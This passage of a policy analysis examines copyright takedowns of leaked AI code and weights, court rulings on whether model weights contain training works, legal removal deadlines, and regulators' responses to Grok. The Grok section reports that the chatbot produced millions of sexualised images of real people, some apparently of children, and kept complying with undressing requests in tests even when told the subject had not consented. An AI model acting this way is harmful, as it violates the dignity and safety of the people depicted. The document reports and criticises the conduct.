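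Anthropic responded much faster than Meta had. GitHub received Anthropic's notice late the same day, according to Ars Technica. The notice listed one repository, posted by a user called nirholas, and nearly 100 of its forks. Anthropic also claimed in the notice that all or most forks were infringing to the same extent, so GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories.

Many of these were legitimate forks of the public Claude Code repository that Anthropic maintains. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one belonged to a developer known as Theo and contained no leaked code, only a proposed edit to a "skill", a set of instructions for the tool. He had no chance to make changes first because, under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, users get that chance when a complaint concerns part of a repository, but GitHub disables the repository directly when the complaint covers all of it.

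Within hours Anthropic cut the notice back to one repository and 96 forks, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, an analysis on the copyright blog IPKat. Because of one sentence in the original notice, GitHub had disabled about 83 repositories for every one that Anthropic still wanted removed. Some of the others may also have contained leaked code, so this ratio isn't an exact error rate, but it is still far worse than anything in the 2016 study.

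The same rule had caused less trouble when networks were smaller. In March 2025 GitHub applied an earlier notice from Anthropic (2025) to 438 repositories, close to the number in the LLaMA case. An order against a model "and all its variants" could go wrong as the 2026 notice did. A host that removed a whole family of models would take down harmless fine-tunes along with the dangerous one, unless it could reliably recognise altered copies.

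The correction was quick because the mistake was public and the sender agreed to retract. If Anthropic had refused, the affected developers would have had to send counter-notices and wait at least 10 business days.

The notice also failed to stop the code from spreading. On the day the wrongful takedowns ended, Ars Technica judged that Anthropic still faced "an extreme uphill battle" to contain it. Developers had meanwhile produced Claw-Code, a rewrite in Python. Its makers cite independent audits that found no Anthropic source code in it, although the IPKat analysis notes that no court has tested this. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so a true rewrite would be lawful. Someone could likewise train a new model to imitate the answers of a removed one. The new model would share none of the old weights, so a claim to own those weights would be hard to extend to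 it.

### Whether weights contain the works they learned from

In both leaks, the company claimed to own the leaked material. A songwriter or photographer could instead claim that the weights contain a copy of a work from the training data. If so, the model file is itself an infringing copy, and a court could order a host to stop offering it. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether weights contain such copies, and reached opposite conclusions.

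The London case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, concerned Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. According to the law firm Cripps, the picture agency Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. That left a claim that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country by letting people download the model. Hogan Lovells' *United Kingdom*, a summary of the case, reports that the judge accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible and that a download can count as an import. But she found that the finished model had never stored or reproduced Getty's pictures, and she reasoned that using copies to make something does not turn the product into a copy.

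In Munich, the music royalty society GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of well-known German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce almost word for word without internet access. The court concluded that the lyrics were in the model's weights and that their presence there was a reproduction under copyright law. OpenAI relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, the court held that the exception did not cover these copies because they were neither temporary nor limited to what the analysis needed.

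The disagreement is about what it means for a model to store something. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word and then choosing one. Training raises the probability of the words that came next in the training text, and for a lyric that appears on thousands of web pages, the right word's probability can come close to 1. If each correct word in a 200-word lyric has a probability of 0.99, the model will produce the whole lyric in about 13% of attempts. At 0.9, it would succeed about once in 1.4 billion attempts. A model that recites a long text on request must therefore contain the information needed to rebuild it, even though nobody could find the text by searching the model's file.

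That reasoning doesn't extend to everything in the training data. A 4-gigabyte image model trained on two billion pictures has room for two bytes per picture, and one full-colour pixel normally takes three. The model therefore can't store them all, although it may memorise a few that appeared many times.

The two findings of fact are therefore compatible. GEMA showed that ChatGPT could recite particular songs, while Getty's claim did not depend on Stable Diffusion containing its pictures. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). There would be a direct conflict only if a British court saw proof of memorisation and still refused to call the weights a copy.

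The Munich court went further in July 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against the music generator Suno. The court compared the model to JPEG pictures and MP3 songs, which discard some detail but still count as copies, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). According to a report on the legal news site Conventus Law, the judges accepted one matching output per work as proof, once they had ruled out chance and suggestive prompting. This would make it fairly easy to prove that a model contains a particular song.

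Critics say that the court confused what a model can produce with what it contains. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the evidence in the OpenAI case was about outputs, and that the court relied on assumptions to draw conclusions about the parameters. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as a reproduction. However, Förster (2026), in lecture slides on AI law, cites a German scholar who finds the core of the ruling convincing.

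The critics are right that a JPEG is a poor comparison in one respect, because any image viewer can open a JPEG, while a model may need the right prompt to reproduce a work. This difference matters less when a simple request is enough to get the lyrics. A ruling that also covered works that take enormous effort to extract would be much harder to defend.

### Where the appeals stand

OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). Förster's slides list the appeal as pending in April 2026. In December 2025, a judge who saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" gave Getty permission to appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* places the hearing in the week of 9 November 2026.

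The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian publisher whose news articles Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly reused. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, whose opinions advise the court without binding it, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. His reasons were that there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He nevertheless took the view that training involves acts of reproduction, and he devoted a section to the trained model itself (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters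 were provisional.

### What a court could order

The Munich court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). But it did not order anyone to destroy a model. Another analysis, on Conventus Law, suggests that OpenAI could respond by filtering outputs, buying licences or retraining future versions. The court acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a finished model.

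A filter is the cheapest of these options, but it only stops ChatGPT from showing the lyrics. They remain in the weights, where the court found a separate infringement. A licence would resolve both infringements, as would retraining the model so that it no longer memorised the songs, at a much higher cost.

With an open-weight model, the developer cannot impose a filter on people who run their own copies. A copyright owner who persuaded a court that the model file contained a song could ask for the whole file to be removed, which would also remove everything else the model does. Compressed copies and fine-tunes would often retain the song, though the owner might have to test each one. An adapter trained on unrelated material probably would not contain it. On the London court's reasoning, the owner could have such a claim only against files that stored the work.

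The second part of *Copyright in Formaldehyde* proposes a less drastic approach. Providers would have a duty to take reasonable precautions, such as removing duplicates from training data, filtering outputs and acting on notices. A user who deliberately extracted an infringing output would bear the main responsibility for it. This approach suits a hosted model, whose provider can act on a notice by blocking one song, but it offers little against a downloaded model.

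### Copyright as a safety tool

Copyright has advantages for anyone who wants a dangerous model off the internet quickly. Hosts already have the forms and staff to handle notices. GitHub disables a repository for everyone instead of geo-blocking it, which avoids the dispute eSafety had with X. The sender doesn't have to show that the material is harmful. American platforms that resist foreign regulators obey the DMCA because it is their own country's law.

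However, only the owner or the owner's agent can send a notice, and owners' interests have little to do with public danger. In March 2023 Meta used copyright to defend the restricted release of LLaMA, but in July it published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for public download. GEMA wants licence fees for training and outputs (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026), so it has no reason to keep a model offline once the developer pays. Copyright notices could therefore remove a harmless model that had memorised some lyrics and leave a dangerous but licensed one online.

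The most worrying models may have no rights holder willing to complain. Someone who deliberately publishes a dangerous model holds whatever rights exist in it. A developer who releases a model under a licence that lets anyone change and share it has given up most grounds for objecting to a fine-tune that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Stricter licences leave the developer more control, but the developer must still choose to use it. In 2026, a project called Heretic withdrew its modified Llama models after a legal notice on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

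A regulator could order a developer to send copyright notices against leaked weights. This might work well for the first few days, when speed matters most. An uploader could then send a counter-notice arguing that nobody owns the copyright in a file of numbers, and the developer would have about two weeks to sue before the file was restored. The regulator could instead rely on songwriters' claims that a model has memorised their lyrics, but large language models commonly memorise some of their training text, so these claims would work about as well against a safe model as against a dangerous one.

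The counter-notice is nevertheless a safeguard that some newer schemes lack, including the US rule that gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images. It sets a date by which material returns unless the complainant is prepared to defend the removal in court. The process has a serious flaw when applied to a model, because it addresses only whether the removal was a mistake about copyright. If the uploader is right about the copyright, the host must restore the weights, however dangerous the model is, to keep its protection against a claim by the uploader.

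## Deadlines of one hour, three hours and 48 hours

American copyright law sets no deadline in hours, but three newer laws do. They differ in who can trigger the deadline, which affects errors as much as its length does.

| | EU terrorist content regulation | India's 2026 rules | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One hour | Three hours | 48 hours |
| What starts the clock | An order from a national authority | A court order or government notice | A request from the person in the image |
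| Who must act | Hosts that make users' material public | Online intermediaries, such as social media platforms | Sites and apps that mainly carry users' posts |
| Penalty | Up to 4% of global turnover for persistent failure | Loss of protection from liability for users' posts | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| AI-made material | Covered if it meets the general definition | Covered, with a separate duty to label it | Covered as "digital forgeries" |

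### The EU's one-hour order

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), a host has one hour from receiving an order to remove terrorist content. An authority that has never sent the host an order must explain the procedure at least 12 hours beforehand, except in an emergency such as an imminent threat to life. The deadline is suspended if the order contains obvious errors or if the host cannot comply for technical reasons outside its control. Material published for education, journalism, art or research does not count as terrorist content.

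The regulation has no special rule for AI. Bomb-making instructions for terrorists count as terrorist content whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, but only once a user has stored them with a host that makes them public. A chatbot's private answer therefore falls outside the law until somebody posts it. A site that hosts AI models stores users' files for the public, so an authority could try to send it a removal order. The authority would then have to show that a file of weights "provides instruction" in making weapons for the purpose of terrorism, which is hard to show for a general-purpose model.

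Hosts nearly always obey removal orders. The Dutch authority, ATKM, issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, and hosts met the deadline in almost every case, according to WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a study for the Dutch government. Those orders made up around 20% of the EU total, which implies roughly 1,650 orders across the EU in two years. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, sent 245 orders in 2025, and hosts failed to carry out 0.8% of them, or about two (heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*, 2026). Ireland's police issued their first order that year, and the content came down (Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*).

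X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists three accounts and 12 posts removed after orders. X withholds such material only within the EU, which is all the regulation requires. The regulation therefore avoids the dispute over worldwide removal that X had with Australia's regulator.

No host in Germany or the Netherlands has had to pay a fine for missing the one-hour deadline. Germany's network regulator did open proceedings against one host for taking too few protective measures. That host received 24 of the 28 orders that other countries sent to German hosts in 2025.

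The BKA, like eSafety, relies mostly on informal requests. It sent 7,240 in 2023, 17,045 in 2024 and 29,792 in 2025, or about 122 for every order that year, and hosts complied with more than nine in ten. Although some requests concerned other kinds of criminal content, Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) credits the requests for the fall in orders from 482 in 2024, because hosts increasingly removed terrorist material before the BKA had to order it. The Dutch authority doesn't send such requests, and WODC recommends that the government consider allowing them.

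### India's three-hour rule

In February 2026, India's government amended its rules for online intermediaries and cut the time for removing unlawful material from 36 hours to three. The three hours begin when a platform receives a court order or a notice from an authorised official. For complaints about intimate images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two.

The grounds for removal are much broader than terrorism and include public order, defamation and friendly relations with other countries. Only senior officials can issue notices, and they must state the legal basis and identify the material. But no judge has to approve a notice first, and three hours leaves a platform almost no time to challenge it in court.

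In India, a platform that fails to act can lose its safe harbour and face lawsuits or prosecution over the post, but there is no set fine for each missed deadline. The amendments also expressly cover AI-made material. Platforms must label lawful synthetic images, audio and video, and the three-hour limit applies to unlawful ones as it does to any other post.

### The Take It Down Act

The US law deals only with intimate images shared without consent. It makes posting them a crime, and since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal duty, confirms in its guidance that the law covers images made or altered with AI (FTC, 2026). The duty was not yet in force when the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images in January 2026.

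The Act is closer to notice and takedown than to a removal order, because a private request triggers the deadline. The victim, or someone acting for them, signs the request, identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was shared without consent. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable for removing it. Unlike the copyright law, the Act does not let the uploader file a counter-notice.

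The platform must also remove known identical copies. It can find them by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each file. Changing a single pixel changes an ordinary hash, so the search misses edited copies. Some hashes still match after small edits, but an edited copy is no longer strictly identical, and an AI tool can make a new fake of the same person in seconds. In either case, the victim may have to file another request.

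The FTC (2026) wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, before the deadline and opened a website for complaints. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies offering nudify services, objecting that the companies gave victims no way to request removal of images on their platforms. A company could apparently fix that by adding a request form and honouring the requests, and still keep making the images.

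By early December 2026, the FTC appears to have neither brought a case against a platform under the Act nor penalized one. In late September it was still inviting people, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report missed deadlines. The closest case came in October, when the FTC (2026) sued a company that sold help to sextortion victims for allegedly misleading its customers. Six months is a short time to investigate and sue a platform, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how many platforms comply.

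In June 2026 the Justice Department seized the web domains of sites that published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026)). A seizure takes a whole site off its address at once, which suits sites that exist to publish such images but would not be an option for a large social network.

### How much difference an hour makes

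Most posts get most of their attention early. Suppose attention to a post halves every h hours, and the post gets 1,000 views in the first h hours. It will get 500 in the next h hours, then 250, and 2,000 in all. After t hours, attention has halved t/h times, so the share of views still to come is 2^(−t/h), and removing the post then prevents that share.

The formula also works from the moment an order arrives, if t is the time the host takes to remove the content. The result is then the share of the remaining exposure that removal prevents. If h is 24 hours, removal after one hour prevents about 97% of that exposure, after three hours 92%, and after 48 hours 25%. If h is one hour, the figures are 50%, 12.5% and almost zero.

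*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites half-lives for posts on several platforms. The table applies the formula to some of them.

| Platform | Half-life | Prevented after 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 24 minutes | 18% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 67% | 30% | 0% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 97% | 90% | 19% |
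| YouTube | 8.8 days | 99.7% | 99% | 85% |

On these figures, the choice between a one-hour and a three-hour deadline matters on Facebook but hardly matters on YouTube. A 48-hour deadline would not protect a victim on Twitter from the first wave of viewers.

The formula assumes that attention keeps falling at the same rate, that nobody copies the post, that removal reaches every viewer, and that each view does equal harm. The first assumption is too simple. If it held, a Facebook post with a half-life of 105 minutes would get 90% of its attention within six hours. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) studied over two million Facebook posts from American news sources and found that reaching 90% of engagement took 30 hours. The sample may differ from the one used to estimate the 105-minute half-life, but a gap this large suggests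 that attention falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

Schneider and Rizoiu's model allows for this. It uses a power law, under which the rate of new reactions drops steeply at first and more slowly later. It also counts the posts that a harmful post sets off, directly or indirectly. If each harmful post directly triggers n others on average, and n is below 1, the whole chain contains 1 + n + n² + …, or 1/(1 − n), posts. If removal cuts n to m, and moderators remove every later harmful post after the same delay, removal prevents a share (n − m)/(1 − m) of the harm.

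By this formula, late removal achieves most against the most viral material, because each prevented post would have led to many more. If removal prevents a quarter of the direct offspring of a post with n = 0.8, then m = 0.6 and the chain shrinks from 5 posts to 2.5, a reduction of 50%. For a less contagious post with n = 0.4, preventing the same fraction gives m = 0.3 and a reduction of only 14%.

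The researchers fitted the model to Twitter discussions under two hashtags from the second half of 2022. Posts tagged #climatescam had a median half-life of only 7.5 minutes, yet removal after 24 hours still prevented 29% of the harm. For the less viral #americafirst it prevented 13%. Putting the three legal deadlines into the model gives these results:

| Hashtag | 1 hour | 3 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
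| #climatescam | 47% | 41% | 26% |
| #americafirst | 23% | 19% | 12% |

Under the simple formula, a half-life of 7.5 minutes would leave almost no harm to prevent after one hour. In the fuller model, slow removal looks much more worthwhile, and the difference between one hour and three looks small. But that model measures harm in further posts, not views, and the researchers used whole discussions, including many harmless posts, to estimate how posts spread. They also assumed that moderators would catch every harmful reply, which is optimistic.

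In either version, speed helps only if attention fades, so neither fits downloaded weights, which stay useful long after people lose interest in the model's page.

### The time before the clock starts

All three deadlines begin only after someone has found the material and asked for its removal. In the simple formula, an hour's delay before that request has the same effect as an hour's delay after it. If a post has a half-life of 24 hours and an authority finds it after three days, only 12.5% of its exposure remains, so even instant removal can't prevent more than that. Finding the post a day earlier would raise that limit to 25%.

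*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the whole delay from posting to removal. It used an EU database in which five platforms had recorded about 510,000 decisions to remove illegal content in 2024. The estimated average delay was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Yet most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between a notification and their response. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone notifies the platform.

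Platforms label over 99% of their removals as breaches of their own terms and may classify the rest inconsistently, which weakens the data. Copyright cases also make up most of the YouTube sample. On TikTok, the average delay was six days for intimate images and eight days for terrorism.

The researchers then simulated how illegal posts spread among about 10,000 accounts. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it prevented at least 95% of the spread. When it took an average of one day, it cut the number of people reached by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days it had no noticeable effect on the amount of illegal content circulating. Slow removal was less effective here than in Schneider and Rizoiu's model, but in both models removal worked better within hours of posting, which a deadline that starts with an order cannot guarantee.

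In the Netherlands, too, WODC found that the main delay comes before the order, while officials search for material by hand, assess it and check with the police that removal won't disrupt an investigation. Better detection would probably help more than a shorter deadline. A regulator therefore needs people or software looking for dangerous AI outputs before it can make much use of an emergency power.

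### Over-removal and small hosts

The main objection to short deadlines is that hosts short of time and facing a fine will remove lawful material to be safe. This concern led France's Constitutional Council to strike down the Avia law in 2020. As Truong and colleagues explain, the law required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours. The Council objected that illegality is often not obvious and that platforms had no time to wait for a judge.

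Evidence of over-removal under the EU regulation is mixed. FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's fundamental rights agency based on 62 interviews, warns of it and finds that moderation can fall disproportionately on Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. WODC, by contrast, found no sign that the Dutch authority systematically orders the removal of lawful content. But nobody has objected to a Dutch order, so no court has tested the authority's judgment. In Germany, people objected to only six of the 245 orders in 2025 (2.4%), but all six objections succeeded, so other mistakes may have gone unchallenged.

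Hosts remove far more content through their own protective measures than in response to orders. German hosts took down 10,562 items this way in 2025 and, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Transparency Report 2024 on addressing terrorist content online published* (2025), 16,771 the year before. Over the two years users made 183 complaints, covering fewer than 1% of removals, and hosts restored the content in 27 cases, or about one in seven. As with copyright notices, a lack of complaints doesn't prove that the removals were correct.

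Defenders of the one-hour rule can reply that an official has already decided the material is illegal, so the host needs the hour only to carry out the decision. In the Netherlands, several reviewers normally assess each item, and about three-quarters of flagged material never leads to an order because it falls in a grey area or is already gone. This is a good defence of the EU rule, but it is weaker for India, where the government can be both complainant and judge. It doesn't apply to the Take It Down Act, because the platform has to assess the victim's request itself. The Act's 48 hours are enough for an obvious case, but a platform that is unsure has a strong incentive to remove the image.

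Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms remove obvious cases immediately and make doubtful material less visible while they review it. This would prevent much of the early exposure without rushing the decision. The approach might also suit an AI service, which could suspend one feature during a review instead of withdrawing the whole model.

WODC reports that smaller providers can find the one-hour deadline harder to meet. Large platforms have staff and automated systems on duty at all hours, whereas one person running a forum may be asleep when the order arrives. The EU regulation eases this by giving hosts a 12-hour warning before a first order and by requiring authorities to consider a host's size when setting penalties. A longer deadline for small hosts would often prevent almost as much exposure. For a post with a half-life of 24 hours, allowing three hours instead of one lowers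 the share of exposure prevented from 97% to 92%.

The European Commission said in February 2026 that it would complete its evaluation of the regulation, which could lead to a revision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026). Changing the deadline would do little about hosts with no office or representative in the EU, which WODC found hardest to reach.

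## Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

A removal order works only if someone can find and identify the material. In late December 2025, users of X began asking the AI chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced these images far faster than any authority could have listed them. xAI, an Elon Musk company that merged with X in 2025, makes Grok. The chatbot has its own X account, so a user could reply to a stranger's photo with a short request, and Grok would post the edited picture in the same conversation.

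On 29 December 2025, X added a tool that let users edit a posted image with one click. Sixteen days later, after objections from several governments, X stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The British and EU regulators investigating X over the sexualised images had not reached a decision by early December 2026.

### From launch to restriction

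| Date | Days since launch | Step | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 4 | India's IT ministry gives X 72 hours to remove unlawful images, review Grok's safeguards and report back | Images and feature |
| 5 January | 7 | Ofcom asks X to explain by 9 January how it is protecting UK users | Feature |
| 8 January | 10 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | Evidence |
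| 9 January | 11 | X lets only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account | Feature (X's own change) |
| 10 January | 12 | Indonesia blocks Grok | Service |
| 11 January | 13 | Malaysia announces a block | Service |
| 12 January | 14 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | Feature and images |
| 14 January | 16 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Feature |
| 14 January | 16 | X stops Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing | Feature (X's own change) |
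| 16 January | 18 | California demands that xAI stop creating and distributing such images | Feature |
| 26 January | 28 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | Feature and images |

X's first public response, at the start of January, was a warning from its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who had uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X did not change the feature until 9 January, a week after India's letter. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom had set a deadline for the same day, which X met.

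Australia's regulator, eSafety, also wrote to X to ask what safeguards it had. eSafety had seen reports about Grok rise from almost none to "several" in a couple of weeks. It said it would use removal notices where the material met the legal threshold. Its enforcement action in 2025 had already led some widely used nudify services to withdraw from Australia.

The change on 14 January applied to paying subscribers too. X also announced a geo-block on generating such pictures where they are illegal, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Ofcom (2026) called X's measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

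### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate produced the best-known estimate, using a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok generated on X between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% of the sample were photorealistic sexualised images, which implies roughly 3 million in total. An estimated 23,000 of those appeared to show children. A submission to Minnesota's legislature calculated the rate as 190 sexualised images a minute, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office later quoted it in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

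With a sample this large, chance is unlikely to shift the 65% by as much as one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on about 100 sampled images, so chance could move it by around 20% in either direction.

Classification is a bigger problem than sampling. The 3 million figure is not a count of illegal images, because a picture of someone in a bikini can count as sexualised and still be lawful. The picture alone also doesn't show whether the person agreed to it, and no one can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by looking.

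An earlier study by the research group AI Forensics covered 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger, but those ages were estimated using Google's Gemini model. The two studies used different categories and dates, so the gap between 53% and 65% doesn't show that the problem was growing.

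### Why removal could not keep up

Grok made 190 sexualised images a minute, so it took 38 seconds to make 121, the number of removal notices eSafety sent in about four years. One notice can cover many posts, but the 65 addresses in the Wakeley notice would have covered only about 20 seconds of Grok's output.

Suppose officials could spot every image the moment it appeared and needed one minute to assess it. They would need 190 people on duty day and night. The images would also stay up until X acted on the orders. If N images appear every hour and each stays up for T hours, then N × T are online at any time. At 11,400 an hour, the result depends on the deadline as follows:

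| Time to removal | Images online at any moment |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11,400 |
| 3 hours | 34,200 |
| 24 hours | 273,600 |
| 48 hours | 547,200 |

A shorter deadline reduces the number of images online but does not affect how fast new ones appear. These figures also assume that every image is detected, but regulators depend heavily on complaints. The handful of reports eSafety received would have led it to very few of the images. Many victims never learn that an image of them exists, and the person who made it may be in another country.

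Indian officials reported on 11 January that X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts in response to India's demand. At the estimated worldwide rate, Grok could generate another 3,500 sexualised images in 18 minutes.

Because xAI hosts the model, it could avoid this problem by switching off the feature or adding a filter, which takes no more work for 3 million images than for 300. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office points out that xAI's witness described image editing as a feature the company could deactivate selectively.

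But a woman whose photo a user had edited on 2 January still needed X to take down the edited image after the feature changed on 14 January.

### Which demands had an effect

India's letter came first and demanded that X both remove images and fix the feature. X removed images but did not change the feature for another week. Most of the later demands concerned the feature. eSafety had still not used its power to issue removal notices, and no order against a particular image appears to have caused either of X's changes.

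Indonesia and Malaysia went further and blocked the whole service. Malaysia's regulator had first asked for better safeguards and objected that X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The nationwide restriction was taking effect on 12 January, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). Both governments in effect used a service block to get the feature changed. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards.

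A block of this kind is crude: it cuts off people who use Grok to write emails, and anyone with a VPN can get around it. The stakes were higher in Britain because the service under investigation was X itself. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a site that does not comply. But on the day it opened the case, Ofcom signalled caution about blocking (Figueiredo, 2026, *X under formal UK probe over Grok's sexualized images*).

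It is unclear which demand made X act on 14 January. In the previous five days, it had faced two national blocks and a British investigation, and California opened its own investigation that day. Bad publicity may have mattered just as much. X applied its geo-block only where the images were illegal, which suggests that legal risk played a part.

### Whether the restrictions held

The 9 January limit on Grok's X account was weak because paying users could still generate sexualised images, and it did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

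The 14 January change greatly reduced what Grok posted publicly, but the chatbot still made such pictures in private. When Reuters reporters tested it with photos of themselves and colleagues, it complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. It did so even when the reporters said the person had not consented, which The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also reports. The tests were small and don't measure how often ordinary users succeeded.

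xAI now says that its image tool, Grok Imagine, has "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). In its court complaint the company reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office treats these totals as an admission that abuse was rampant. They could also reflect better detection, and without monthly figures it is impossible to tell how much of the abuse came after January.

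### Investigations and lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, 275 days after opening its case, Ofcom said it had moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. It narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints because X had improved its age checks, according to The News International. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. By early December it had announced neither decision.

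British law also gives Ofcom more power over an AI picture once a user has posted it on X than over the service that made it. The law treats the shared picture like any other post, according to the law firm Katten. But Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for generating illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* mentions that the UK's data protection regulator has opened a separate investigation.

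The European Commission had also not decided its case by 3 December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined the three annual risk reports X has published under that law and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. She also asks whether Europe needed its new ban on nudification tools, in force since 2 December, or should have enforced the rules it had. Her question is fair, since the existing rules required X to look for such risks before anyone complained. Cook and Chan (2026) explain, in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, that the EU's 120 million euro fine on X in late 2025 concerned its blue checkmarks and other matters unrelated to Grok's images.

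Victims have filed their own lawsuits. Five children have brought a class action against xAI in California, two families have sued in Arkansas, and a British member of parliament has sued over fake images of her. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, has set aside over half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. xAI has also begun suing users who it alleges got around its filters.

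### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota passed a law aimed at the feature itself. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users make a realistic image that shows an intimate body part of an identifiable person when the original picture didn't show it. Software that depends on substantial human skill, such as a conventional photo editor, is exempt. A company can face a civil penalty of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Of the 198 lawmakers who voted, only one opposed it.

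The governor signed the law on 7 May, to take effect on 1 August. xAI sued on 27 July. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a longer injunction on 4 September. In the second ruling, he wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also refused to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026).

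On 2 October, a federal appeals court suspended the Minnesota law after 62 days in force, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. The law had some effect in that time without a fine. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling.

xAI accepts that the state may try to stop people from spreading fake nudes without consent. It argues that the law restricts speech because of its content, so it must pass strict scrutiny, a test that requires the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. In xAI's view the law covers too much. It has no exception for political, artistic or medical images, and it applies even if the person in the picture agreed. One of xAI's examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The company also objects that it could be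 liable for a picture that breaks its own rules and that it did not know about. Existing laws against people who share such images, together with the Take It Down Act, would in its view restrict less speech.

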